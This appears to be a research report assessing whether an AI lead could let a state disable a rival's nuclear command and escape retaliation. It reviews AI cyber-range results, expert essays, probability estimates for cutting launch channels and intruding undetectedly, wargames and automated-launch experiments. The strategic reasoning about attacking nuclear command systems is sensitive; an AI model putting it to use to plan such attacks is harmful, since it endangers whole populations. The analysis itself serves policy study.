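No published test requires a model to attack equipment without a copy of it, a manual or a connection to it. The Astra models succeeded on Zero Energy largely by experimenting. On a live launch network, each experiment would risk exposing the intruder and ending the secrecy on which the attack depended.

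AISI's ranges also do not include air gaps. They test what a model can do once it has reached the network. The next version of Zero Energy will include a test that starts outside the network, but a model that gets in will still have done so over a network connection. Crossing an air gap may take a spy or a corrupted supplier, and cyber ranges do not measure how much AI might help an attacker find or deceive one.

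These tests also do not cover electronic attack. AI might help to choose frequencies or imitate a signal, but its skill at finding software flaws is poor evidence of how well it would do either.

The largest gap is between succeeding in repeated runs and succeeding against many targets at once. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs, but a model with a true success rate of 78 per cent would have a one-in-twenty chance of the same record. The American silo missiles have 45 launch centres, five in each of nine squadrons, and an attacker would normally have to silence at least four in every squadron. With an independent 78 per cent chance at each centre, an attacker would manage this only about 4 per cent of the time, and would still have to deal with the aircraft that can launch the missiles. With a 99 per cent chance at each centre, it would silence enough of them about 99 per cent of the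 time. A flaw shared by all 45 centres could greatly improve the less reliable attacker's chances, but the attacker would have to know that they shared it.

Showing 99 per cent reliability with the same confidence would take about 300 successful runs in a row. At $168 a run, that would cost AISI around $50,000 on a range it had built. An attacker could do the same with a copy of its rival's network, but it would not know how accurate the copy was and could not rehearse on the real network.

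## Estimates of whether an AI lead could stop retaliation

AI tests measure skill at breaking into networks, which is only one part of disarming a nuclear rival. Several writers have tried to judge whether a state with much stronger AI could carry out the whole task, attacking a nuclear power and escaping retaliation. Their assessments, published in essays, blog posts and an interview, rely mainly on public information and include few probabilities.

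The attacker might want total paralysis, in which no order to retaliate reaches a usable weapon. It might settle for delay, which would give it extra minutes or hours to destroy weapons before the order gets through. Or it might try to limit the retaliation to a level that its missile defences can handle or its leaders will tolerate. Hardly any of these writers think a cyber attack could achieve total paralysis, even among those who think deterrence is in danger. They disagree about whether delay, physical strikes and missile defence could together reduce retaliation enough.

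### Six requirements for a disarming strike

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the most detailed case that an AI lead could endanger deterrence. Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, lists six things an attacker would have to do at once: stop its rival from launching on warning, destroy the rival's submarines, destroy its mobile launchers, destroy its silos, intercept any missiles that survived, and overcome its own leaders' nuclear taboo, the strong reluctance to use nuclear weapons.

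He thinks these requirements have protected deterrence because meeting them all costs too much, not because it is physically impossible. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the side building missiles wins the spending race. He argues that by the mid-2030s, AI could do most of the design, testing and paperwork that make military hardware expensive. If interceptors then cost $100,000 and the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, the side with better AI would win the race.

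That example needs interceptors to become a hundred times cheaper. Elsewhere in the article Pimpale predicts a tenfold fall in military costs, which would only make the interceptor as cheap as the missile. Even a tenfold fall looks hard on his own figures. Research and administration make up roughly 50 to 70 per cent of spending at two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. If AI did all that work for nothing, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The remaining spending includes welding, assembly and materials, although AI could also make some components much cheaper to design and test.

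With cheaper hardware, the attacker could build satellites that search for submarines with radar and lasers, underwater drones that track them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles could carry smaller warheads, which might cut civilian deaths from millions to tens of thousands and so weaken the taboo on using nuclear weapons. Pimpale expects it to become significantly easier to hunt submarines, intercept missiles and overcome the taboo. He does not include attacks on nuclear command in this group. He thinks an attacker is unlikely to hack warning systems outright, but could use flaws found by AI to confuse their operators, slow them down or make them doubt their data.

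Pimpale's longer companion piece, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, examines the command system link by link. He relies mostly on the American system and assumes that the Russian and Chinese ones are similar. He considers every link to submarines vulnerable, because the large transmitters on land are easy targets, and the backup aircraft have weaker signals and would probably be on the ground in peacetime. Mobile launchers could lose contact if the attacker destroyed communications satellites. Silos are harder to isolate because they can receive orders through buried cables, and extra cables are cheap. He concludes that an attempt to cut off all of a state's forces is unlikely to work if the state has prepared, but might work today if it has not.

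He expects AI to help disrupt launch on warning most directly through cyber attack, but he also calls cyber attack the hardest method to guarantee. He considers disrupting launch on warning necessary but not sufficient, and says that missile defence makes the whole scheme viable. He says the communications links to submarines are the easiest to cut, but that submarines also lose the least by waiting for an order.

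He also points out that an attacker that killed the rival's leaders would have nobody left to accept its demand for surrender. Cutting the leaders' communications would cause a similar problem, because it would prevent them from ordering their forces to stand down as well as to fire.

### Superintelligence as a wonder weapon

Pimpale's attacker has AI that works like a large staff of fast engineers. Others expect far more from superintelligence, AI that surpasses people in every intellectual field. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US Army's academy, quotes a report's claim that a country with sole possession of superintelligence might be "as overwhelming as the Conquistadors to the Aztecs". According to the essay, this is because superintelligence might produce a "wonder weapon" able to override cyber defences and disable an enemy's command systems.

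This is the closest any of these writers comes to predicting total paralysis by cyber means, but the essay does not explain how such a weapon would work. Its comparison also leaves out the central difficulty of retaliation, since the Aztecs could not have struck Spain. The essay presents the claim only as a possibility and argues that AI will speed up and distort nuclear deterrence without ending it. One reason it gives is that powerful AI might take years or decades to spread, as electricity and the internet did.

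Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has predicted that superintelligent AI will use sensors to find nuclear weapons and billions of tiny drones to disable them. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) are unsure about this prediction. They write that nobody can hack nuclear weapons directly because the weapons are not networked, but that AI might be able to hack the systems that transmit launch orders. Their claim about the weapons is too simple, because a missile still receives radio signals and new software. Their warning against assuming that a sufficiently advanced AI could do anything is more persuasive.

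### Why retaliation might survive

In *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, a November 2025 interview by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the two guests argue that deterrence will probably hold. Winter-Levy is a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Lalwani used to direct technology policy at the White House's National Security Council.

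Winter-Levy regards cyber attack as the most plausible way for AI to damage a command system, and the hardest to assess. AI might help an attacker track mobile command posts or target satellites. It would help much less against a bunker 700 metres underground, which would probably survive a direct nuclear hit even if the attacker knew where it was.

He gives three reasons why a cyber attack would be difficult. Nuclear states defend these networks heavily and run several of them on different software. The attacker would probably need to stay inside the networks for a long time, and discovery could set off a dangerous escalation. The attacker also could not test its malware on the real target. The strongest AI test results came after the interview. They weaken the first reason, because varied software is less of an obstacle to a model that finds flaws quickly, but do little to weaken the other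 two.

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, republished by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, collects arguments on both sides without endorsing all of them. One argument is that even an early superintelligence would struggle to neutralise a nuclear arsenal, because a state can thoroughly air-gap its command system and physical sabotage would probably miss some weapons, perhaps leaving dozens of warheads for retaliation.

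Air gaps can fail, as at Natanz, but even an attack that crossed them could leave some warheads usable. The Pentagon estimated that China had 600 warheads in 2025, according to Pimpale. If all of them were ready to fire and an attacker disabled 95 per cent, 30 would remain.

The online essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that redundancy would preserve a state's ability to order retaliation. Orders can travel through several kinds of equipment, and other people can take over if the leaders die. Even after a wave of assassinations and an internet shutdown, an order could still go out through a hardened satellite or an airborne command post. The author thinks an attacker could more realistically suppress decisions for a few minutes or hours.

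The author expects deterrence mainly to buy time, which helps only a country that can use it. China could probably strengthen its forces quickly enough because it has its own AI industry. Russia has a much larger arsenal but almost no ability to compete in AI, so it might decline economically until it could no longer resist pressure. The smaller nuclear powers would be easier to disarm than either.

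### Cutting five channels

Redundancy works well if the channels fail independently. If a state has five channels, any one of which can carry a launch order, an attacker with a 95 per cent chance of cutting each channel has about a 77 per cent chance (0.95⁵) of cutting all of them. A 99 per cent chance for each raises that to about 95 per cent. To be 99 per cent sure of cutting all five, the attacker would need a 99.8 per cent chance for each. These figures are illustrative, since no public evidence gives the real ones.

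Common-mode failure changes the result. If one exploit works either on all five channels or on none, four of them add no protection.

| Chance of cutting each channel | Chance of cutting all five if they fail independently | Chance of cutting all five through one shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 50% |
| 95% | 77% | 95% |
| 99% | 95% | 99% |

A shared flaw therefore helps a mediocre attacker most. An excellent attacker gains less, and might not know whether the channels share a flaw. If it had a 95 per cent chance of cutting each channel and thought there was an even chance that they shared a flaw, it would put its chance of cutting all five at about 86 per cent.

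Relying on a flaw shared by all five channels is also risky. A single exploit that is 95 per cent reliable has a 5 per cent chance of cutting none of them, and one repair by the defender would protect all five. An attacker with five separate exploits, each equally reliable, is almost certain to cut at least three channels.

A channel that the attacker has not discovered could matter even more. Suppose the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of disabling each of the five channels it knows about, but there is a one-in-five chance that its rival has a sixth. Its overall chance of success falls from 95 to 76 per cent. Greater skill at breaking into networks would not solve this problem unless it also helped the attacker find the sixth channel.

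Cutting every channel could itself lead to a launch if the defender has a fail-deadly system. Suppose a system like Perimeter launches 90 per cent of the time once contact is lost and nuclear weapons have exploded. An attacker with a 95 per cent chance of cutting every channel would face about a 5 per cent chance of retaliation through a normal order and an 86 per cent chance through the fail-deadly system, for a total of about 90 per cent. Raising the chance of a complete cut to 99 per cent would lower that total by less than half a percentage point, so the attacker would also have to disable the fail-deadly system to prevent retaliation.

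Goldstein and Salib fear that AI could push more states towards such systems. They describe one that would launch automatically unless somebody sent it a coded stop signal at regular intervals. If an ordinary fault blocked that signal long enough to trigger a launch once a century on average, the chance of an accidental launch within ten years would be nearly 10 per cent.

### Delay combined with strikes

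Delaying a rival's retaliation is easier than preventing it altogether. Winter-Levy suggests that a cyber attack could slow the rival's response while the attacker tracked the rival's submarines and mobile launchers.

To destroy silos before their missiles are launched, the attacker needs to delay the launch order only briefly. Pimpale estimates that leaders would need at least 15 minutes to assess an attack and order a response, while missiles fired from submarines near the coast could reach targets far inland in about ten. On those figures, the attacker could destroy the silos before the order went out, even without hacking anything.

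A cyber attack could still help if the attacker did not have enough fast missiles near its rival's coast. Pimpale recounts a 2006 scenario by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, who calculated that a disarming strike on Russia would take 2,890 warheads. Submarines, bombers and cruise missiles would strike first, and land-based missiles would follow a few minutes later. Confusion in Moscow could keep Russian missiles in their silos until the second wave arrived. Pimpale guesses that killing the leaders would delay retaliation by about ten minutes, although his summary gives tens of minutes. Making the defender unsure whether the attack was real, or who had launched it, might add a few more minutes.

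Mobile launchers that have left their bases would take far longer to destroy. If a defender had 100 of them and an attacker could find and destroy half of the survivors every two hours, the defender would lose about eight during a 15-minute delay. It would have 12 or 13 left after six hours and one or two after 12, so the second six hours would destroy only about 11. Assuming a constant rate favours the attacker, because the last launchers would probably be the best hidden. Twelve hours might also be long enough for the defender to restore a communications link.

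A delay of a few hours would not help the attacker much against submarines unless it had already found them. Pimpale therefore prefers a surprise attack in peacetime, when mobile launchers are in garrison and only a few submarines are at sea.

The attacker's missile defences would have to stop whatever survived. If the defender fired 25 warheads and the attacker had a 90 per cent chance of stopping each one, the attacker would have only a 7 per cent chance of stopping them all. On average, two or three would get through. To have a 90 per cent chance of stopping them all, the attacker would need a 99.6 per cent chance of stopping each one. Pimpale puts the accuracy of current American interceptors at 55 per cent. At that accuracy, seven independent shots at each warhead, or 175 in total, would in theory be enough. That is four times as many interceptors as the United States has, and decoys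 would increase the number needed. A fault common to all the interceptors could still let every warhead through.

Pimpale envisages about 100,000 interceptors in space. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that stopping each North Korean Hwasong-18 missile would take more than 1,600, because the interceptors must cover the whole planet and most would be in the wrong place. If the requirement rose in proportion to the number of missiles, 100,000 interceptors could stop about 60 Hwasong-18s launched together, and far fewer missiles of faster types. Such a defence could not replace a disarming strike, but it would make a partly successful one much more attractive. A delay that let the attacker destroy just 50 more missiles might then decide whether the plan looked feasible.

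### Rehearsing on a copy

The attacker could not practise the attack on the real target. Winter-Levy points out that a test that disrupted a rival's nuclear network might look like the beginning of a first strike. It would also reveal the exploit and could let the rival fix the flaw, which is the source of the cyber commitment problem. The attacker would have to practise on a physical or virtual copy, which would be only as accurate as the attacker's intelligence about a very secret system.

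AI could help to build a more detailed copy of the target system and run the attack on it thousands of times. These trials would reveal mistakes in the attack but not in the copy. For example, an attack might work 99 per cent of the time on the copy, but there might be a 20 per cent chance that the copy is wrong in some important way and that the attack would work only 30 per cent of the time as a result. Its real chance of success would then be about 85 per cent, and more practice on the same copy would barely improve that figure.

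The attacker could also simulate hundreds of plausible versions of its rival's system and choose an attack that worked on nearly all of them. This would help with uncertainty the attacker knew about, such as which of two programs a launch centre used, but the attack could still fail if the rival had a backup radio that none of the versions included.

Deep access to the real network would be a better substitute for rehearsal. An intruder could copy the software and settings, see what operators do when equipment fails, and watch the rival's exercises. It might also cause brief faults to see which backups take over. But the risk of discovery would grow the longer the intruder stayed. If that risk were 1 per cent each week, the intruder would have about a 35 per cent chance of remaining undetected for two years. Pimpale adds that a defender who detected a probe might raise its alert level, which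 would send launchers and submarines into hiding and make the strike much harder.

Even an intruder that stayed hidden would mostly see the system as it works in peacetime. In a crisis, leaders may move, command aircraft may take off and reserve transmitters may come into use. The intruder also couldn't learn from the network whether an officer who lost contact would wait, improvise or follow sealed instructions. Deep access could therefore make an attacker quite confident of cutting a particular channel, but much less confident of preventing retaliation.

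Lalwani questions whether a president would trust an AI system that reported the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have at least as much reason to doubt a prediction that an untested exploit would work.

### Assumptions that divide the authors

The assessments disagree partly because they assume different timing. Pimpale considers a surprise attack that catches most weapons in known places, while Winter-Levy and Lalwani mostly discuss launchers and submarines that are already hidden, so both assessments could be right. A peacetime attack is technically easier, but a leader would have to start a nuclear war without the pressure of a crisis. There is more motive to attack during a crisis, but the rival also has time to disperse its forces.

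Estimates also differ on how quickly the defender can respond. Pimpale thinks that an attacker could be ready to strike two to five years after gaining a sufficient AI lead, whereas a new class of submarine would take at least five to seven years even with very advanced AI. Winter-Levy and Lalwani reply to this kind of argument that the defender does not need equally advanced technology, because it can hang netting over roads, build decoys or drive its launchers faster. But the defender has to know that it is in danger. Winter-Levy notes that a rival could see a huge sensor network or missile shield being built, but might not notice that AI had made another country better at analysing intelligence it already collects. An intrusion into a command network would be similarly hard to see.

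AI may also help a defender hide its forces. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts fears of a disarming strike with RAND researcher Edward Geist's view that AI could be a "fog of war machine" that makes deception more effective. The Modern War Institute essay gives the example of underwater drones that imitate missile submarines. A defender could also use decoys in its command system, such as false networks for an intruder to find. Pimpale gives deception less weight because he assumes that the attacker's AI is much better and can overcome each new countermeasure faster than the defender can devise it.

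Analysts also disagree about how much retaliation an attacker would accept. In the traditional view of mutual destruction, an attack that eliminates 90 per cent of a large arsenal has failed, because the remaining 10 per cent would devastate the attacker. Supporters of damage limitation see a great difference between losing two cities and losing 20. As Winter-Levy says, this is a political judgement, so better estimates of AI capability would not settle it.

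Rivals might act before anyone knows whether an AI lead could stop retaliation. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predict that states will sabotage any rival's aggressive attempt to dominate through AI, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Delaney estimates a chance of about 25 per cent that such threats or attacks will delay American AI development by at least six months. He multiplies three guesses: a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence, a 60 per cent chance that it would then act, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. The first guess is about what China would believe, so it could be right even if an American attack on China's nuclear forces would fail.

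A laggard that holds this belief could also make its own forces more dangerous. Pimpale expects frightened states to build more weapons, shorten their decision times and rely more on launch on warning. Winter-Levy adds that some might predelegate launch authority. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, states that doubt their second-strike capability are more likely to take dangerous risks with AI in their own nuclear systems. A laggard that feared the leader's AI might therefore rush weaker AI into its warning network and introduce new flaws.

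## Wargames and survey experiments

A leader with a working exploit would have to decide whether to trust it, and a leader who suspected one in their own systems would have to decide whether to wait or fire. No public record shows a government making either decision in a war, so researchers have studied these decisions with wargames and survey experiments.

European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) describes Proud Prophet, a 1983 American wargame that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange and helped turn US policy away from the idea that governments could control nuclear escalation. A single game shows only what one group did once, so to measure an exploit's effect, researchers have to run the same crisis many times, with and without it. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) did this in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, with 580 players in 115 teams over about two years.

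### One crisis, four conditions

Each team of four to six people played the cabinet of a fictional country, Our State. Its neighbour, Other State, had comparable armed forces, a similar economy and its own nuclear weapons. In the first scenario, Other State stirs up an uprising in the Gray Region, a semi-autonomous part of Our State, then claims the region and says it will defend it by any means, including nuclear weapons. In the second, Other State invades and mobilises its nuclear forces, and the players learn that it is considering using them first. All 115 teams played the first scenario and 97 played the second.

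The teams chose from a list of 16 actions and explained their plan in writing. Players also filled in individual surveys about their reasons. The two scenarios took about three hours in total.

Schneider and colleagues randomly assigned each team an exploit against Other State's NC3, a vulnerability in its own NC3, both, or neither.

Teams that held the exploit read that it had "a high probability of success" and "cuts off Other State's ability to launch nuclear attacks". It would be "effective for an undetermined amount of time" and "relatively covert", although "full attribution may be possible in the long run". It was also "unclear how long this exploit/access against NC3 will exist". Vulnerable teams read a nearly identical description of an exploit that Other State held against them, and learned that it was unclear how to remove the weakness.

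### What the teams did

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. Most relied on diplomacy, sanctions and defensive military moves, and a third put their nuclear forces on alert. In the second scenario, 85 per cent of the plans included air attacks and 81 per cent included nuclear alerts. Nine of the 97 teams (9 per cent) used nuclear weapons, and all nine had an exploit.

| Condition | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Used exploit, first scenario | Used exploit, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
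|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit, own NC3 secure | 41% | 45% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit, own NC3 vulnerable | 38% | About half as often | 92% | 11% |
| No exploit, own NC3 vulnerable | 28% | None given | None given | 0% |
| No exploit, own NC3 secure | 28% | None given | None given | 0% |

In the second scenario, almost 90 per cent of the teams with an exploit put their nuclear forces on alert. The teams with only a vulnerability were the least likely to do so.

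Each condition had only about 20 to 30 teams, so the percentages are less precise than they look. If the exploit had made no difference, the chance of all nine nuclear attacks coming from teams that had it would be well under 1 per cent, so that result is hard to dismiss. The difference between 21 and 11 per cent is much weaker evidence. If nine attacks fell at random among two equal groups of 25 teams, one group would have at least twice as many as the other nearly half the time. The gap in alerts in the first scenario could also be luck, since a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in five.

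### Confidence in the exploit

Theorists had given reasons to expect that a hidden exploit would embolden its owner and that a state afraid of losing its weapons would fire first. The teams' behaviour fits the first expectation far better than the second.

The most common reason players gave for using the exploit was to limit Other State's ability to launch a nuclear attack. Many also thought the exploit was less likely than an air strike to escalate the crisis, because it was covert and Other State might not work out who was responsible. Many of the teams that did not use it were saving it for the second scenario, and many others feared nuclear retaliation.

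The exploit was also associated with plans for physical attacks. In their written plans for the second scenario, 43 teams discussed attacking Other State's nuclear forces or the system that commanded them. Twenty planned to use only the cyber attack, 19 planned to combine it with other kinds of attack, and four, none of which had received an exploit, planned only other kinds of attack. One team that had an exploit and no vulnerability proposed to attack Other State's NC3, destroy its nuclear weapons with conventional strikes, retake the lost territory and force a surrender. Gartzke and Lindsay feared this combination, in which a temporary loss of command gives the attacker a reason to strike the weapons quickly.

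Schneider and colleagues think the teams with exploits raised their alert levels as a precaution against retaliation. Other State would presumably see the alert without knowing about the exploit, and could interpret the alert as preparation for a nuclear attack.

They also conclude that the players were overconfident. Use of the exploit alone does not establish this, because the players had good reason to believe it would probably work. The comparison with the vulnerable teams is also slightly uneven. Teams with the exploit read a plain statement that it had a high probability of success, while vulnerable teams read that Other State "assesses" that its own attack would probably succeed. A careful player could reasonably trust the plain statement more than a report of what the enemy believed.

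Better evidence of overconfidence comes from the teams that received no exploit. In the second scenario, a little over 30 per cent of them included a cyber attack on Other State's NC3 in their plans, although they had been told they had no access to it. Some may have chosen it only because it seems to have been on the list of actions, but others built their whole plan around it. If people assume they can disable a nuclear command system after being told they can't, a real government with a strong AI programme might well overrate its chances too.

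That bears on the earlier doubt about the bargaining models. An attacker that thought it might have missed a backup channel would be much more cautious, but few players seem to have worried about this. The briefing did little to prompt them, since it did not mention Other State's backup systems.

Teams were less likely to use an exploit if they were vulnerable themselves, but only while the crisis was mild. In the first scenario, teams with both an exploit and a vulnerability used the exploit about half as often as teams with an exploit alone. In the second, more severe scenario, they used it slightly more often than those teams did. One team with both reasoned that its own command system must already be compromised, so it should attack Other State's to gain time. Each side's ability to disable the other's NC3 would therefore be a poor safeguard against such attacks in a severe crisis.

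### Fear without pre-emption

None of the teams that had only a vulnerability used nuclear weapons. In the first scenario, about 60 per cent of the players on these teams said the vulnerability made them more restrained about nuclear use, compared with 48 per cent in the second. One player said there were "doubts on [whether] our nuclear deterrence was real". Others thought their weapons might not work.

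No team's written plan gave fear of a cyber attack as a reason for using nuclear weapons. Most players on one team did say in the survey that their vulnerability had encouraged nuclear use, but that team also had an exploit, and most of its members said the exploit had too. These results support Kroenig and Massa's objection that leaders who fear losing their weapons have better choices than firing them.

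This restraint is less reassuring to the vulnerable country. If that country holds back because it doubts its weapons will fire, its rival has already gained part of what it wanted from the exploit.

The game also does not rule out pre-emption. Just over 20 teams played the second scenario with only a vulnerability. Even if 13 per cent of such teams would fire first in the long run, a sample of 22 would contain no nuclear use about one time in 20. If the true rate were 3 per cent, it would contain none about half the time. Even a 3 per cent chance of nuclear war per crisis is serious, because it would add up to about 14 per cent over five crises.

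### Giving up control of the launch

Some vulnerable teams tried to make sure that they could retaliate without a working command system. Schneider and colleagues quote plans from four teams:

- A team with both an exploit and a vulnerability gave lower-level commanders authority to retaliate after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on its NC3, and planned to tell Other State.
- One vulnerable team wanted to emphasise "dead hand orders" to its nuclear forces, so that Other State would expect to be destroyed if it struck first.
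- Another planned to disable its command system so that its forces could operate autonomously.
- A fourth would announce that every nuclear site, including submarines, would launch automatically if the country suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war.

The last plan goes well beyond protecting the ability to retaliate, because it threatens nuclear war over a conventional defeat. The first would treat a cyber attack as grounds for a nuclear response, even if the attack killed nobody and no missiles followed. Eisenhower's instructions and the reported conditions for Perimeter were both stricter, requiring evidence of nuclear explosions before a nuclear attack on the enemy's homeland.

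Schneider and colleagues write that many teams turned to predelegation or automation, but they give no number and do not compare the four conditions. It is therefore unclear whether 5 or 50 per cent of vulnerable teams did so, or how many secure teams would have done the same in a crisis this severe. The quotations establish that some players thought of it within a couple of hours and, as far as the published account shows, without anyone suggesting it. This evidence is useful but weaker than the figures for nuclear use.

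The game also could not show what such arrangements would lead to. Players could not see a commander with delegated authority misread a power failure, and they faced no penalty for taking the risk. A real government would face objections from its generals and would have to live with the arrangement for years.

### Limits of the game

Nobody played Other State. Each team made one set of decisions per scenario and never learned how Other State responded or whether the exploit worked. This allowed Schneider and colleagues to compare 115 teams facing the same crisis, but it also meant that no team discovered that some of the enemy's missiles could still fire. Many teams did consider Other State's response, writing plans that depended on what it did next.

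Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the exploit strong. Earlier research had found that cyber operations rarely change how people behave in a crisis, and they wanted a test in which finding no effect would still be informative. They acknowledge that such an exploit is unlikely to exist unless the target has a highly centralised NC3 with very few backups. The results therefore apply to leaders who believe they have an almost ideal exploit. The game did not test the weaker exploits that an attacker would be more likely to have, such as one with a 40 per cent chance of success or one that would block silo missiles but not submarines.

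Players could also feel justified in using the exploit, because Our State was defending its own territory against an invader that was threatening nuclear war. An exploit may look much less acceptable to a state that leads in AI and is starting a war.

About 71 per cent of the players were American, 73 per cent were male, and 56 per cent described themselves as senior professionals. Some had worked on nuclear policy, and players in the virtual games ranged from students to a former head of state. There is little sign that expertise made teams more cautious. In the second scenario, six of the 48 teams that included somebody with nuclear expertise used nuclear weapons, compared with three of the other 49. Those numbers are too small to show that expertise made nuclear use more likely.

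The games included Indian and Pakistani experts in Thailand, who played only the first scenario. The published list of nationalities includes no Russians or Chinese, and too few teams came from any country other than the United States to tell whether Russian or Chinese officials would act differently.

Teams may also be more restrained than the leaders they represent, because teammates can block a nuclear strike that an American president could order over his cabinet's objections. One player who wanted to use nuclear weapons reported being "overruled and impeached as head of executive". Another wanted to use a cyber attack to disable Other State's ability to retaliate and then launch a nuclear strike, but the rest of the team refused.

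### When one side is always behind

The two countries in the game were equal apart from the exploit and the vulnerability. A state far behind in AI, by contrast, would have to assume that its rival could find another flaw after it repaired the first one.

In the game, many vulnerable teams planned to repair the flaw or demonstrate that their command system could withstand an attack, even though their briefing said it was unclear how to do so. These plans were one source of calm, but a laggard that had already repaired several flaws and kept finding intruders might have less faith in them.

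A laggard would also risk more by showing restraint than a team in the game did. The team risked losing one region in one crisis, whereas a laggard might have to give way repeatedly. It might also have years between crises to change its command system. A laggard therefore seems more likely to respond with predelegation and automation than with a sudden nuclear attack, since these measures might restore deterrence without starting a war. The game did not test this, but the vulnerable teams' plans lend it some support.

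A state that trails in AI may be under more pressure to fire first if its arsenal is small. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, Schneider sets out the argument that a state such as North Korea would need "only a small nudge" about the weakness of its command system to fire first. The wargame did not test this directly because the teams with vulnerable command systems had forces as strong as their rival's.

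Schneider and colleagues asked players how their plans would have changed against a stronger or a weaker opponent. In both scenarios, at least 40 per cent said an imbalance in either direction would have made them use more cyber operations. In the first scenario, most answers also indicated more conventional attacks. Because players were answering a hypothetical question about a hypothetical crisis, their answers are a reason to run the game with unequal opponents but cannot replace doing so.

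Players knew that their exploit could disappear at any time, which gave them a reason to use it while they could. A state with a permanent lead in AI might feel less of this pressure if it expected to find a replacement quickly. It would still have little reason to doubt itself, if the players' behaviour is any guide.

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis simulations run in early 2023 with players who had at least ten years of national security experience. The researchers randomly varied how much the players knew about how extensively a rival great power had built AI into its national security system. This resembles the laggard's uncertainty about an AI leader more closely than the 2023 cyber-nuclear game does, but general knowledge of a rival's AI differs from a warning that the rival can disable one's nuclear command.

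Another game, Tantalus, concerns whether a threatened state could deter its rival. According to War on the Rocks, threats of punishment deterred players from cyber operations as often as from conventional attacks, but players made such threats much less often when they expected a cyber operation. Vulnerable governments might therefore be neglecting a safer remedy than automation. A state that threatens to retaliate for an attack on NC3 must still be able to notice the attack and have a means of retaliating that the attack has not disabled.

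### Threatening with a machine

If a state that trails in AI automated its nuclear launch system, its rivals would have to decide whether to take the threat seriously. In *Delegating Destruction* (2026), the American political scientists Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz tested a related question with members of the British public and parliament. They started from the game of chicken, in which a driver who throws the steering wheel out of the car can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. A machine that launches nuclear weapons might have the same effect, because it would launch even if doing so were suicidal.

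Respondents read about an imagined Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version, people keep control of the launch. In the other, an AI system will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect such an attack. British and American intelligence confirm that this system is on.

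In the first study, in September 2023, 800 members of the public each read one of the two versions. Those who read about the automated threat put the chance that Russia would carry out its threat 12.3 percentage points higher than those who read about the ordinary one. They were also more likely to want to back down. About 20 per cent of them strongly opposed crossing Putin's red line, compared with 10.9 per cent of the other group.

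A sentence in that study stressed that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed it for a second study of about 1,060 people in February 2024, since a real system might include a way to override the computer. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2025), which gives fuller results, reports that respondents still found the automated threat more believable. They were also somewhat less willing to cross the red line, but the difference was no longer statistically significant.

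In October 2024, 117 members of parliament read both versions of the threat in random order. Their answers followed a different pattern from the public's:

| Members of parliament | Vague threat | Explicit threat, human control | Explicit threat, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average estimated chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if NATO crossed the red line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to crossing it, on a seven-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
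| Average estimated chance of accidental nuclear use | Not asked | 26.3% | 28.2% |

The MPs thought Russia was about equally likely to carry out the threat whether or not it was automated. Yet support for crossing the red line was about 9 percentage points lower when the threat was automated, equivalent to roughly ten of the 117 MPs. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a machine was involved, because nobody can bargain with it. MPs may also have expected voters to forgive them more easily for giving in to an unprecedented threat. The study did not test either explanation.

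Only the first study, which had the most dramatic wording, clearly supports the simple argument that automation makes a threat more believable and people therefore give in. Among MPs, whether Putin made an explicit nuclear threat mattered more than whether a machine would carry it out. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, a later summary, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) write of the MPs and the public together that automated threats were more credible, which overstates the result for the MPs.

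The experiment also concerns coercion, not retaliation. In it, Russia uses the automated system to protect a conquest, and a conventional attack on its troops would trigger the system. A state that lags in AI and fears for its NC3 would want a system that fired after a nuclear attack, when its leaders could no longer send an order. Schwartz and Horowitz make this distinction and describe the Soviet Dead Hand as fundamentally defensive.

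The difference affects how automation could make a threat more credible. People doubt that a leader would start a nuclear war over Estonia, so a machine might make that threat more believable by removing the leader's choice. They have less reason to doubt that he would want to retaliate after nuclear weapons had destroyed his cities, but they may doubt that his order would arrive. The experiment gave respondents no information about the state of Russia's command links. A laggard could plausibly gain more from automation than the experiment suggests, but nobody has tested this.

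A laggard that automated its nuclear launch system would also have to convince the AI leader that the system existed. The respondents were told that British and American intelligence had reported it, whereas an AI leader would have to judge for itself. Members of the public in the first study also put the risk of accidental launch about 13 percentage points higher for the automated system than for the ordinary one. That fear could persuade a rival to back down in a crisis, or to look for a way to disable the system beforehand. Schwartz and Horowitz list hacking among the dangers of automated launch, including hacking by a rival to prevent retaliation. A laggard that replaced its launch officers with software would be relying on the kind of system that an AI leader is best equipped to attack.

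## What nuclear states' doctrines, laws and pledges say about attacks on command

Several nuclear states have published part of their response to threats against their command systems in laws, doctrines and policy reviews. These texts show what a government wants its rivals to believe, which may differ from its secret orders. In 1964, for example, President Johnson publicly denied that commanders had advance authority to use nuclear weapons, although secret orders gave some of them that authority.

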